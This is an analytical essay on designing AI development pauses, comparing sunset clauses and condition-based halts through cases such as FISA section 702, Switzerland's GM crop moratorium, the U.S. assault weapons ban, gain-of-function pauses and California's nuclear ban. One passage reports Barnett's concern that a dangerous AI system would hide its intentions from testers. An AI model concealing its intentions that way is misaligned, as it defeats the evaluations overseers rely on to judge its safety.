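An expiry date makes legislators reconsider a measure. Alexander Hamilton used this argument to defend the U.S. Constitution's two-year limit on army funding. Congress would have to debate the army regularly and vote on it "in the face of their constituents", as Gersen quotes him, and the opposition could use each debate to warn the public. An open-ended halt could continue because no committee chair wanted to spend time on it. Expiring laws give chairs less choice about what to take up, and in 1992 they significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 per cent of committee chairs in Congress.

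Expiry also keeps power with the legislature. In *Delegation and Time*, Adler and Walker (2019) argue that Congress should reauthorise regulatory programmes more often, because it has given agencies broad powers and seldom revisited them. A condition-based halt that relies on an agency's judgement can loosen or tighten when the agency's leaders change, without any vote in Congress. With a fixed-duration pause, the risk is that a later Congress will want something different. Gersen calls the first risk bureaucratic drift and the second legislative drift, and people choosing between the designs have to decide which worries them more.

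A forced vote does not guarantee that anyone will use the evidence. Gersen cites a tax credit for employers who hired disadvantaged workers, which Congress extended and made permanent despite extensive evidence that it had little effect on hiring. But in 1992 Congress let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire. Kysar is more pessimistic and argues that pressure from interest groups often stops lawmakers from acting on what they have learned.

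The best argument for putting an end date on a pause is that legislators can learn more before making a long-term commitment. Gersen favours temporary laws for newly recognised risks, where the first decision is likely to be wrong and public alarm may be out of proportion. Some of what legislators learn may mislead them, though, because companies that expect a law to lapse will not adapt to it as they would to a permanent one. If an AI company waited out a one-year pause by keeping its staff and plans ready, legislators could infer little from its costs about those of a ten-year halt. Gersen therefore thinks temporary laws work better when the information comes from outside sources, such as scientific research. Safety research during an AI pause would provide this kind of information.

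Kysar objects that lawmakers seldom know how long a temporary law should last. If Congress sets a one-year pause and the crucial experiments take two years, it will vote on renewal knowing roughly what it knew at the start. Under the 60-vote rule, the pause would then expire unless its supporters had kept nearly all their votes.

The argument from new information also assumes that legislators can correct a mistake after they discover it. Yudkowsky rejected an end date because he thinks a first mistake with superhuman AI would be fatal. But a pause that lasts too long can do permanent harm, such as deaths that a new medicine would have prevented.

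### Lobbying, hostages and habit

Most of the evidence against sunsets comes from American tax law. As Orszag and Gale (2003) showed in *Sunsets in the Tax Code*, expiring tax provisions were minor until 2001, when Congress passed a huge tax cut that was to expire at the end of 2010. Kysar counted fewer than two dozen expiring provisions in the early 1990s, while a congressional list published in 2010 contained 251. Budget rules encouraged the growth, because a tax cut with an early end date looks cheaper in official estimates. In *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code*, Viswanathan (2007) regards many of these provisions as permanent laws in disguise.

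Kysar mainly objects that when a tax break is always about to expire, legislators can keep collecting support from the groups lobbying to renew it. Gersen replies that a group will pay less for three years of benefits than for a permanent law, so the total need not be higher. Repeated dealings also let legislators punish lobbyists who misled them the last time. For example, an AI company that wrongly predicted a one-year pause would ruin the economy would have to explain its mistake when the year ended.

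A deadline also lets anyone whose vote is needed for renewal demand an unrelated concession. A 2015 law protects American companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats. In June 2026, Roll Call reported that Congress had not agreed on a long-term renewal, partly because of political objections to a federal cybersecurity agency. Senators could make similar demands over the renewal of an AI pause, and they would have more leverage as the end date approached.

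An open-ended halt gives the other side the same kind of leverage. If researchers solved the safety problem and Congress had to pass a law to end the halt, 41 senators could block the law until they got higher taxes on AI companies or protection for workers. Unlike with an expiring pause, there would be no deadline for a deal, so the bargaining could drag on while development remained stopped.

The third complaint is that legislators renew temporary laws out of habit. *Unintended Legislative Inertia* (Eyal-Cohen, 2021) follows a subsidy that Congress adopted as a local fix for a temporary problem, and that grew in scope and size until it became exceedingly difficult to repeal. But habitual renewal and hostage-taking cannot both be the rule, since threatening to let a law lapse is ineffective if everyone expects its renewal. Gersen found that neither automatic renewal nor automatic expiry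 was normal. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* concludes from evidence on American states that sunsets work best when legislators might let a programme lapse and must actively choose to keep it.

Much of this may not apply to an AI pause. A tax break or subsidy greatly benefits a small group, who will work hard to renew it, while the cost is spread over all taxpayers. With a pause, the costs would fall heavily on a few rich companies, which would want it to lapse, and the benefits would be spread over the whole public, most of whom would never contact a legislator about it. The forces that make temporary tax breaks permanent would therefore work against renewing a pause. Kysar also says the presumption against expiring laws should be weaker in emergencies and for experiments, which covers much of the case for a short pause.

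### Extending and ending a treaty

Changing a treaty's default outcome can require every party's agreement. A country is bound only by what it has agreed to, so if a treaty expires and has no rule for extending it, each party can refuse to continue. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, if a treaty has no end date and doesn't provide a way out, each party can refuse to end it.

Suppose ten countries have agreed to halt frontier AI development. Under a five-year treaty, a country that refuses to extend the halt is no longer bound by it after the five years, even if the other nine want to continue. The nine could extend it among themselves, but there would be little point if the tenth were the United States or China. Under an open-ended treaty, a single country could keep the halt legally in force by withholding its consent when the other nine want to end it.

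Unanimity becomes harder to reach as the number of parties grows. Finke assumes an agreement among China and the members of NATO, 33 countries in all. If each had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing to an extension and decided independently, the chance that all 33 would agree would be 72 per cent. Allies often decide together, which would raise the odds, but a single reluctant government could still prevent a unanimous decision.

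The drafters can choose a different rule. Finke considers a treaty that ends with a conference where the parties vote on an extension, and the treaty could let a majority decide for everyone. This exit is easy to verify because nobody could dispute whether the date had arrived. But Finke warns that the end date would give companies and other interested groups a common moment to press governments.

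Unanimity also protects an open-ended treaty less than the 60-vote rule protects a law. An AI company has to obey a federal halt even if most senators oppose it, but a government can leave a treaty that has a withdrawal clause, and if the treaty has only two parties, one government's departure ends it. A departing government would still usually have to give notice, whereas it can get out of an expiring treaty just by declining to extend it.

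## What happens when the end date of a law or moratorium arrives?

Legislatures usually renew temporary measures when their end dates arrive, but one senator or an unrelated dispute can block the renewal of a measure that almost everyone wants to keep. No country has reached the end date of a binding AI pause, so the evidence comes from other fields, mainly American surveillance and security law. Swiss farmers, American gun makers and flu researchers have worked under temporary bans, which resemble an AI pause more closely than those laws do.

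### Surveillance powers with end dates

When Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it set an end date of 31 December 2005 for 16 of the act's surveillance provisions. In March 2006, after a brief delay, Congress made 14 of them permanent. The Senate voted 89 to 10 for the renewal and the House 280 to 138.

Congress kept an end date on the other two provisions and on a third that it had added in 2004. One of these, section 215, let investigators get court orders for "any tangible thing" relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation. Another allowed wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone, and the last allowed surveillance of foreign "lone wolf" terrorists with no known link to a foreign group.

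*Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists nine deadlines for renewing these surveillance powers between 2005 and 2020. Congress met seven of them, missed the one in June 2015 by a day, and never renewed the powers after the last, on 15 March 2020.

The one-day lapse in 2015 followed a dispute over section 215. Two years earlier, the press had revealed that the National Security Agency was using the section to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress then passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which renewed the three powers but put new limits on the government's intelligence gathering. The deadline helped critics of bulk collection because supporters of the program could not keep the existing law by blocking every bill.

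In 2020 the House and Senate passed different versions of a renewal bill. The House passed a three-year extension with modest reforms in the week before the deadline, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The vote was 278 to 136. The Senate did not pass an amended version until May, by 80 to 16, and Holland & Knight's *House Expected to Consider Senate-Amended FISA Reauthorization Bill on May 27* described the bill's prospects in the House as unclear. President Trump then threatened a veto, and House leaders dropped the vote. The powers lapsed even though large majorities in both chambers voted for some form of renewal. Investigators could still use them in investigations that had begun before the deadline, as Liu notes.

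Another surveillance power, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, lasted longer. It let American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from phone and internet companies without a court order for each target. It grew out of a 180-day stopgap law that Congress passed in August 2007. The stopgap expired in February 2008, and Congress took until July to pass section 702, also with an end date. Every renewal set a new end date, and Congress generally used renewals to amend the programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

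The 2024 renewal lasted two years and passed with the votes of 147 House Democrats (71 per cent), according to a fact sheet from the House Intelligence Committee Democrats. As its deadline of 20 April 2026 approached, members disagreed over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' messages. Congress extended the deadline twice, on 17 April to 30 April, and on 30 April to 12 June. The Senate approved the first extension by voice vote, according to NTD's *Senate Approves Short-Term Extension of FISA* (2026). The House approved the second by 261 to 111, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026), and no senator objected.

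Republicans were then close to assembling a bipartisan coalition for a longer renewal, according to Axios' *House rejects last-ditch FISA extension ahead of Friday deadline* (2026). But President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats said Pulte might use the programme to spy on the president's opponents, and they withdrew their support.

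On 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against opening debate on a three-year renewal, with seven Republicans and all but one Democrat opposed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Seven Republicans vote against FISA extension after bipartisan plan blows up* (2026). Six days later the House voted 198 to 218 against a bill that would have extended the deadline by only 20 days. Just seven Democrats supported it, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, accused Democrats in the Congressional Record (2026) of taking the programme "hostage to make a political point". The previous section described this use of a deadline as a risk for an AI pause. Here it ended the legal authority for a programme that, according to its defenders, supplied more than 60 percent of the intelligence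 in the president's daily briefing.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continued. Under a transition clause, existing court orders stay in force until they expire, and in March the intelligence court had reportedly approved another year of collection. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that companies must still obey existing government directives and are still protected from lawsuits when they do. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

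The transition clause made it easier to vote against renewal. Jamie Raskin, who spoke for the Democrats in the June debate, told the House that the deadline would leave surveillance unchanged for another nine months. A similar clause in an AI pause could keep limits on training runs in force for some months after the pause lapsed. This would give supporters more time to find votes, but wavering legislators would feel less pressure to decide.

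By 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to revive section 702 through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). *Don't put Section 702 spying law renewal in defense bill* (Starks, 2026) reported that 27 civil liberties groups opposed doing so without a warrant requirement. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted Congress to act before the end of the year and warned that the new Congress, with Democrats controlling both chambers, would pass a very different version.

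Section 702's deadlines made Congress re-examine the programme. In 2024 it wrote the FBI's approval procedures for searching Americans' data into law, and by the FBI's count, such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The deadline was only partly responsible for the drop, since the FBI had already adopted the procedures. Raskin also alleged in June that the FBI had built a system to get around them and did not know how many searches it had run.

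### A five-year crop moratorium in its third decade

Switzerland has the closest thing to a long-running technology pause with a fixed duration. In November 2005, its voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops commercially. According to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page from the federal biosafety committee (SECB), scientists may still run field trials and shops may sell approved genetically modified food.

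Campaigners had argued that the moratorium would give scientists time to fill gaps in their knowledge. A month after the vote, the government started a national research programme on the benefits and risks of genetically modified plants, but the final report was not due until mid-2012, well after the moratorium was set to end in 2010. Voters had chosen the five-year term before anyone had planned the research, which is the problem Kysar saw in temporary laws. In *GMO-free agriculture*, the Swiss Federal Council therefore proposed a three-year extension, to 27 November 2013. When it opened the consultation on the extension, it said it wanted the scientists to finish "without political pressure".

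In 2012 the researchers reported finding no evidence that the genetically modified crops then in commercial use harmed health or the environment. Parliament extended the moratorium anyway, to the end of 2017 and then to the end of 2021. By then the government was giving different reasons. The Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements* mentions doubts about whether farmers could grow modified and ordinary crops side by side without mixing them. The government would draft rules for such farming if consumers became more willing to accept the crops and farmers showed real interest.

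In 2021 the Swiss Parliament extended the moratorium for another four years. The National Council, the lower house, voted 144 to 27 for the extension, with 19 abstentions, according to AgroPages' *National Council must report on coexistence and liability*. By then the debate had shifted to gene editing, which can change a plant without adding foreign genes. Parliament also asked the government to propose rules for gene-edited plants by mid-2024, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament paves way for genome editing*. The government did not put a draft law out for consultation until 2025.

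Parliament then extended the moratorium, which voters had originally adopted for five years, for a fifth time. It now runs until the end of 2030, when it will have lasted 25 years. A parliamentary committee had wanted only two more years, but the government argued for five. The National Council agreed to five by 153 votes to 42, as Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* reported, and nobody in the upper house voted against it.

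Parliament's reasons for extending the moratorium changed over time. If voters in 2005 had instead adopted a halt that would end when the research programme found no special danger, it could have ended in 2012. The fixed-duration moratorium outlasted the condition its supporters had first given because Parliament could give a new reason for each extension.

The moratorium was also easy to renew. VLOG, a German association that campaigns for food without genetic engineering, cites a survey in which 79 per cent of Swiss people supported an extension. Syngenta and Bayer, which sell genetically modified seed, financed the platform that ran the survey, so the figure is unlikely to be inflated. Swiss farmers had shown little interest in genetically modified crops, and seed companies could sell them in much larger markets. Renewal needed only ordinary majorities in the two chambers of Parliament,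 and the Swiss government cannot veto Parliament's laws. Supporters of an AI pause in the US Congress would face higher voting thresholds and would be asking companies to give up far more.

### Popular measures that lapsed

The American ban on assault weapons began with less support than the Swiss moratorium. In May 1994 the House passed the ban on making and selling certain semi-automatic weapons by 216 votes to 214. It became law that September as part of a larger crime bill and was set to expire after ten years.

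Opponents of the ban won a House majority in that November's elections, and in March 1996 the House voted 239 to 173 to repeal it. The Senate never took up the bill, and President Clinton would have vetoed it, so the ban stayed in force.

By 2004 supporters of the federal assault weapons ban had a harder task than its opponents. In March the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year extension of the ban to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The National Rifle Association, the main gun-owners' lobby, then asked senators to defeat the whole bill, and they did, 90 to 8. President Bush had said he would sign an extension but did not press Congress for one, and House leaders never held a vote. The ban lapsed on 13 September 2004. In a National Annenberg Election Survey that month, 68 per cent of respondents wanted Congress to extend it.

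The ban shows the effect of an end date better than most cases do, because it faced both a repeal attempt and a deadline. Without the end date, the 52 senators who supported the ban in 2004 could have protected it from repeal. But the ban passed the House by only two votes, and it may have needed the end date to win enough support.

Legislators also had little evidence that the ban worked. Christopher Koper and colleagues evaluated it for the Justice Department in 2004 and expected renewal to have a small effect on gun violence at best. Owners could keep weapons and large magazines made before the ban, and so many remained in circulation that ten years was too short to show the ban's full effect. An AI pause could have the same problem if existing models and chips remained in use and its main benefits took years to appear.

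Congress has also let measures lapse when almost nobody opposed them. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which date from the mid-2000s, required about 3,200 high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against attack. On 25 July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for two years. Senators then tried to pass the extension by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected because he wanted more scrutiny of whether federal programmes duplicated one another, and the programme lapsed.

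The programme's authority expired at the end of that week. Inspectors could no longer enforce security plans, and facilities could no longer use the programme to check new employees against the government's terrorist watchlist. The chemical industry itself wanted the programme back, but Congress had not restored it two years later.

Senate leaders could have passed the bill over Paul's objection with several days of debate and 60 votes, but the summer recess was about to begin and other bills also needed floor time. One objection can be enough to block a measure that few senators care about. An AI pause would attract far more attention, so its supporters could expect a full debate, but they would also face many more opponents.

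Paul also held up renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. The law expired on 30 September 2025, even though members of both parties in both chambers wanted to renew it. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that the House Homeland Security Committee had voted unanimously to extend it through 2035. Paul chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law and will not support a long-term renewal unless Congress adds an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

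Since then Congress has kept reviving the law for short periods in government funding bills. It has lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026) and is now in force only until 11 December 2026. Thirty-five business groups are asking Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*, 2026).

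The law's uncertain status seems to have done modest damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share information about threats, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in their sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining in. Companies that already had the staff and systems for sharing apparently carried on because they expected Congress to revive the law.

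### The 60-day research pause that lasted a year

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that a laboratory accident or a terrorist could start a pandemic. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on research that might make the virus more transmissible. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments and international organisations discuss how to handle it.

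In February, experts at a World Health Organization meeting recommended extending the 60-day pause while they dealt with public concerns and reviewed safety conditions. The researchers continued the pause after the 60 days ended, without setting a new end date.

The pause began with an end date but became closer to a halt that lasts until conditions are met. On 23 January 2013, just over a year after the announcement, 40 researchers declared it over. They said its aims had been met in some countries and nearly met in others, and that work should resume only where governments had decided on the conditions for it. Scientists in the United States, and those elsewhere with American funding, were to wait for new rules from the American government.

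This case gives some support to people who expect a short AI pause to grow into a longer one. The researchers could extend the pause by doing nothing, without a vote in any legislature. They also had good reason to wait for their funders, because the field was small and many of its laboratories depended on public money. AI companies, by contrast, raise most of their money from investors and customers who want new models, and a company that waited past an agreed date could lose business to one that did not. A halt to frontier training would also affect the main business of some AI companies, while the flu researchers stopped one kind of experiment and could work on other projects.

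### How often do legislatures renew?

Well-known cases give a poor estimate of how often temporary measures survive, because people write about the dramatic ones. Reviews of state agencies provide a larger sample. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1981.

Common Cause, which had campaigned for sunset laws, reported in 1982 that states had reviewed roughly 1,500 agencies and abolished about one in five. This suggests that legislators were not renewing agencies automatically. But many of the abolished agencies were minor licensing boards or bodies that had stopped doing much, and closing them met little resistance. The renewal rate for a large and controversial measure could be quite different.

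In its first round of sunset reviews, Colorado reviewed 13 agencies and abolished three small ones. The reviews cost far more than the closures saved. Richard Kearney surveyed the states' experience in 1990 and found that about a dozen had repealed or suspended their sunset laws. Legislators complained about the time and expense of the reviews, and about lobbying by the professions whose boards were under review.

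Texas kept its sunset reviews and gave them a permanent staff. By the count of its Sunset Advisory Commission, the state has abolished about 40 agencies since the commission began work in 1977, and merged or transferred about 50 more. The commission estimates the savings at around $1 billion, many times what the reviews cost, though it has an interest in a high figure. The contrast with Colorado's first round suggests that a review needs staff and time to be useful. Legislators who wanted to weigh new evidence when an AI pause ends would have to pay someone to collect it well before the deadline.

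In the federal budget, an end date often has no effect. Congress usually passes one law that authorises spending on a programme for several years and separate laws that provide the money each year. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2024 that Congress had provided $516 billion that year for activities whose authorisation had expired. Over $100 billion of this was for veterans' medical care, whose authorisation had run out in 1998.

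These programmes continue because Congress can still fund them after their authorisation expires. House rules allow members to object to unauthorised spending, but the House routinely waives those rules. An agency that still has its legal powers and its budget can operate for decades after its authorisation has expired. An AI pause would be different, because companies would obey a ban on training only while it was in force, and Congress could not extend the ban just by funding its enforcement.

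The word "sunset" covers deadlines with very different effects. A high renewal rate among state licensing boards is weak evidence of what would happen to a ban on training runs, and the $516 billion reflects congressional habits more than how often Congress chooses to renew a law. Nobody has measured how often legislatures renew temporary bans on a technology, and the few known cases are too different from one another to give a reliable average.

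### What separates renewals from lapses?

The table compares the main cases by who wanted renewal, who resisted it, and what it would have taken.

| Measure | Who wanted to keep it | Who resisted | What renewal required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss crop moratorium | Most voters and many farmers | Some legislators and seed companies | Ordinary majorities in two chambers | Five extensions |
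| Section 702, 2026 | Intelligence agencies and Republican leaders | Democrats and privacy-minded Republicans | 60 senators, a House majority and the president | Lapse, with collection continuing |
| Assault weapons ban, 2004 | Most of the public and a narrow Senate majority | The gun lobby and House leaders | 60 senators, a House vote and the president | Lapse |
| Chemical plant security, 2023 | The House, the agency and the industry | One senator | No objections, or several days of Senate debate | Lapse |
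| Cyber information sharing, 2025 | Both parties and business groups | One committee chair | The chair's consent, or a place in another bill | Lapses and short revivals |
| H5N1 pause, 2012 | The researchers and public health officials | Some other scientists | Nothing, since the pause was voluntary | About ten months past its end date |

Organised beneficiaries improve a measure's chances of renewal but cannot guarantee it. Intelligence agencies, chemical companies and 35 business groups all failed to get long-term renewals through Congress. These cases fit Gersen's finding that neither automatic renewal nor automatic expiry is normal.

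Organised opponents seem to matter more than public support. Surveys found majority support for both the Swiss moratorium and the American assault weapons ban when they were due to expire, but only the Swiss moratorium was extended. Few people in Switzerland had much to lose from another extension, whereas the American gun lobby could mobilise millions of owners and had allies in charge of the House. The two countries also have different voting rules, so these two cases cannot show how much of the difference was due to the opposition.

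Congress is more likely to renew a measure if supporters can attach it to a bill that has to pass. Congress revived the cyber law through funding bills even though the responsible committee chair opposed a long-term renewal, and it extended section 702 through the defence bill in 2023. But the measure then depends on what happens to the larger bill. The cyber law's revivals have been short because the funding bills covered short periods.

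The consequences of a lapse also affect how hard people work to reverse it. Section 702 collection continued and companies kept sharing information about cyber threats, so Congress could leave both disputes unresolved. If an AI pause lapsed, companies could begin large training runs at once, but any serious harm might not appear until much later. By then the companies would have spent heavily on the new models and have more reason to oppose another pause.

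Of these cases, the assault weapons ban is probably the best guide to a fixed-duration AI pause in the United States. Both restrict an industry to benefit a large public, and both need 60 votes in the Senate. But gun makers could still sell modified versions of many banned weapons during the ban, while a ban on frontier training would leave AI companies fewer legal substitutes. AI companies could therefore oppose renewal even more strongly than gun makers did, though a serious accident or new evidence of danger could change their minds or persuade enough legislators to renew the pause.

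## What happens to halts that are to last until a condition is met?

Some halts that were meant to last until a condition was met ended within a few years, and others have lasted for decades. Matthew Barnett, who took part in the 2023 debate that Alexander reviewed, estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years through legal restrictions with no fixed expiry date.

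### Barnett's forecast and the reply to it

Barnett saw three ways this could happen. Governments could write a long halt into law from the start, or they could regulate so strictly that nobody could build anything new, even though building remained legal. They could also begin with a short pause and keep extending it. His example was Germany, which announced a three-month nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and went on to close all its nuclear plants. This example is weaker evidence than it looks, because a 2002 law had already committed the country to closing them, and in 2010 the government had only postponed the closures.

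Barnett expected an AI halt to last because nobody knew how to prove an AI system safe. Many researchers worry that a dangerous system would hide its intentions from the people testing it. If companies had to prove that their systems were not doing this, he doubted they could do so within decades. He also thought people with other motives, such as fear of losing their jobs, might take over the campaign for a halt and keep it going.

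Supporters of a halt reply that it should last as long as the danger does. If the halt is meant to prevent a catastrophe, lifting it while one is still likely would defeat its purpose, however many years have passed. Some also doubt that a worldwide halt would have a set length, since governments would lift it only when they agreed that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking.

Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, takes a position between these two in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He thinks an ideally coordinated world would probably delay superintelligence by several years or more. But he warns against requiring a formal proof of safety or near-total consensus before lifting a halt, because in the meantime people keep dying of other causes and civilisation remains exposed to threats such as nuclear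 war and engineered pandemics.

Carlsmith suggests comparing the benefits of another year of delay with its harms. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year, and he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1 per cent a year. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, another year of delay is worth it if it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations.

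Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20 per cent, and successive years of safety research would lower it by 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5 percentage points. After three years, the risk would be 10.5 per cent. People who counted only the lives of those now living would end the halt then, because a fourth year would lower the risk by 0.5 points and they would need about 0.75 to justify the delay. People who cared mainly about humanity's survival would continue, because 0.5 is well above the 0.1 points they would need.

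On this reasoning, it can be right to end a halt while AI is still dangerous, if further delay has almost stopped making it safer. The calculation depends on forecasts of future research, which people will dispute. Carlsmith expects research to easily justify further delay for some years, though maybe not for decades.

### Recombinant DNA: seven months

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the combination, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One could make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, into bacteria.

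Berg and his colleagues wanted the pause to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better "or until adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread". Accepting either condition made the pause much easier to end, because measuring the hazards would take years but biologists could start designing containment at once. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines.

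The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. About 140 people attended, most of them scientists. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. For riskier experiments, researchers would need specially built laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. In June 1976 the NIH issued detailed guidelines, which the scientists it funded had to follow.

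The voluntary pause therefore lasted about seven months, or almost two years if counted until the NIH guidelines. Scientists ended it because they had agreed on containment, though they did not yet know how dangerous the experiments were. In one of the main tests of the danger, researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria. They published largely reassuring results in 1979, after the NIH had begun relaxing its rules.

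The people who wanted to do the experiments had also written the condition and judged whether they had met it. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own review. In July 1976 it asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on the riskier experiments for three months, later extended the moratorium, and appointed a panel of residents to study the question. The panel recommended going ahead with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977.

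### Gain-of-function research: two pauses for a policy

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other organism new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. The bird flu experiments that led to the 2012 pause were gain-of-function research. In 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu viruses at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It also asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily.

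The funding pause began on 17 October 2014 and was to last until the government adopted a new policy on such research. The government set no deadline for adopting one. An advisory board spent a year and a half on the question and reported in May 2016. The White House published criteria for reviewing risky projects in January 2017, and the health department adopted its own review process on 19 December 2017. The NIH lifted the pause the same day, after 38 months.

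During those 38 months, scientists could ask for exemptions. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and the NIH later let 10 of them continue, five on flu and five on MERS. The exemptions made the long wait easier for researchers, but they also meant officials were deciding which experiments were acceptable before they had a policy for doing so.

Adopting a policy is an easy condition to verify, but it is weak evidence that the research has become safe. Under the 2017 process, a panel in the health department reviewed only the projects that funding agencies sent it, and the agencies sent only a handful in the first few years. Critics thought the agencies were letting risky work through without review.

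In May 2025 President Trump ordered a second halt, which required agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the White House completed a new policy. The order allowed 120 days for this, but the White House did not release the policy until late July 2026, almost eleven months after the deadline in early September 2025.

This time, the government shut the research down instead of lifting the halt once the policy was complete, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy denies federal funding to seven kinds of experiment, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. They include work that could make a pathogen more transmissible and attempts to recreate extinct pathogens, such as the 1918 flu virus. An independent board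 will assess other potentially dangerous projects, which the funding agencies used to assess themselves.

Forty projects that the government paused in 2025 remain paused, Huxiu reports. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Agencies had 120 days to publish detailed guidance, which put the deadline in late November 2026. Privately funded research can continue unless Congress restricts it by law.

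Even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording will make the rules more confusing, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long argued for stricter control, told reporters that the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice.

Both halts were to last until a new policy was issued. The 2017 policy allowed the research to resume under review, but the 2026 policy turned much of a temporary suspension into a lasting ban on federal funding. With this kind of condition, whoever writes the policy decides whether the work resumes. Scientists waiting in 2025 for the halt to end could not tell from the order whether they would get their projects back.

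### Nuclear power in California: fifty years

California has barred new nuclear power plants since 1976. The law, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 25524.2* (2019), keeps the ban in place until the state's Energy Commission finds that a "demonstrated technology or means" of permanently disposing of highly radioactive waste exists and the federal government has approved the method. A companion section sets a similar condition about reprocessing used fuel. Legislators exempted reactors at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre.

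The legislators specified in unusual detail how the halt could end. The commission could make its finding before the waste site was open or even built. After a favourable finding, it would have to wait 100 legislative days before approving a plant, and in that time either house could reject the finding by majority vote. If the commission reconsidered and reached the same conclusion, the two houses could stop it only by passing a law.

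Nobody has used this procedure to lift the ban, because the commission has never made the finding. The federal regulator has not found that a demonstrated disposal technology exists either, according to a state Senate analysis, Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026). The federal government was supposed to start taking used fuel from power plants by 1998. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the permanent site, but legal challenges, technical problems and rising costs delayed the project, and the country still has no permanent site.

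A company that wanted to build a reactor in California could do almost nothing to meet the condition, because even if it designed a safer reactor, it had no power to approve a waste site. The utility PG&E had hoped to build ten nuclear plants along the coast, according to *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (Christie, 2026), published by the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supports the law. PG&E challenged the ban and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in 1983. The court accepted that a state could refuse new plants on economic grounds, since nobody could estimate their cost without knowing what would happen to the waste.

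Companies could still try to change the law. Half a dozen bills to get around it have failed over the past twenty years, by Christie's count. In April 2026 a committee of the state Assembly killed a bill to allow small reactors. Assemblymember Lisa Calderon had proposed exempting any reactor design licensed by federal regulators since 2005, but she removed the exemption to save her bill and asked for a study instead.

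Governor Gavin Newsom signed that bill on 30 September 2026, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry* (2026). The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026), gives the Energy Commission until 1 January 2028 to assess new nuclear power and recommend changes to state law, including to the two sections that contain the ban. The Assembly approved the bill by 71 votes to 1. The ban stays in force until legislators act on the recommendations.

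The new law also lets state agencies study nuclear power as a long-term source of electricity despite the ban. Calderon said the agencies had left nuclear power out of their 2021 plans for reaching 100 per cent clean electricity because of the ban. If so, the ban had discouraged officials from collecting some of the information legislators would need to decide whether to keep it.

### How other states ended their nuclear bans

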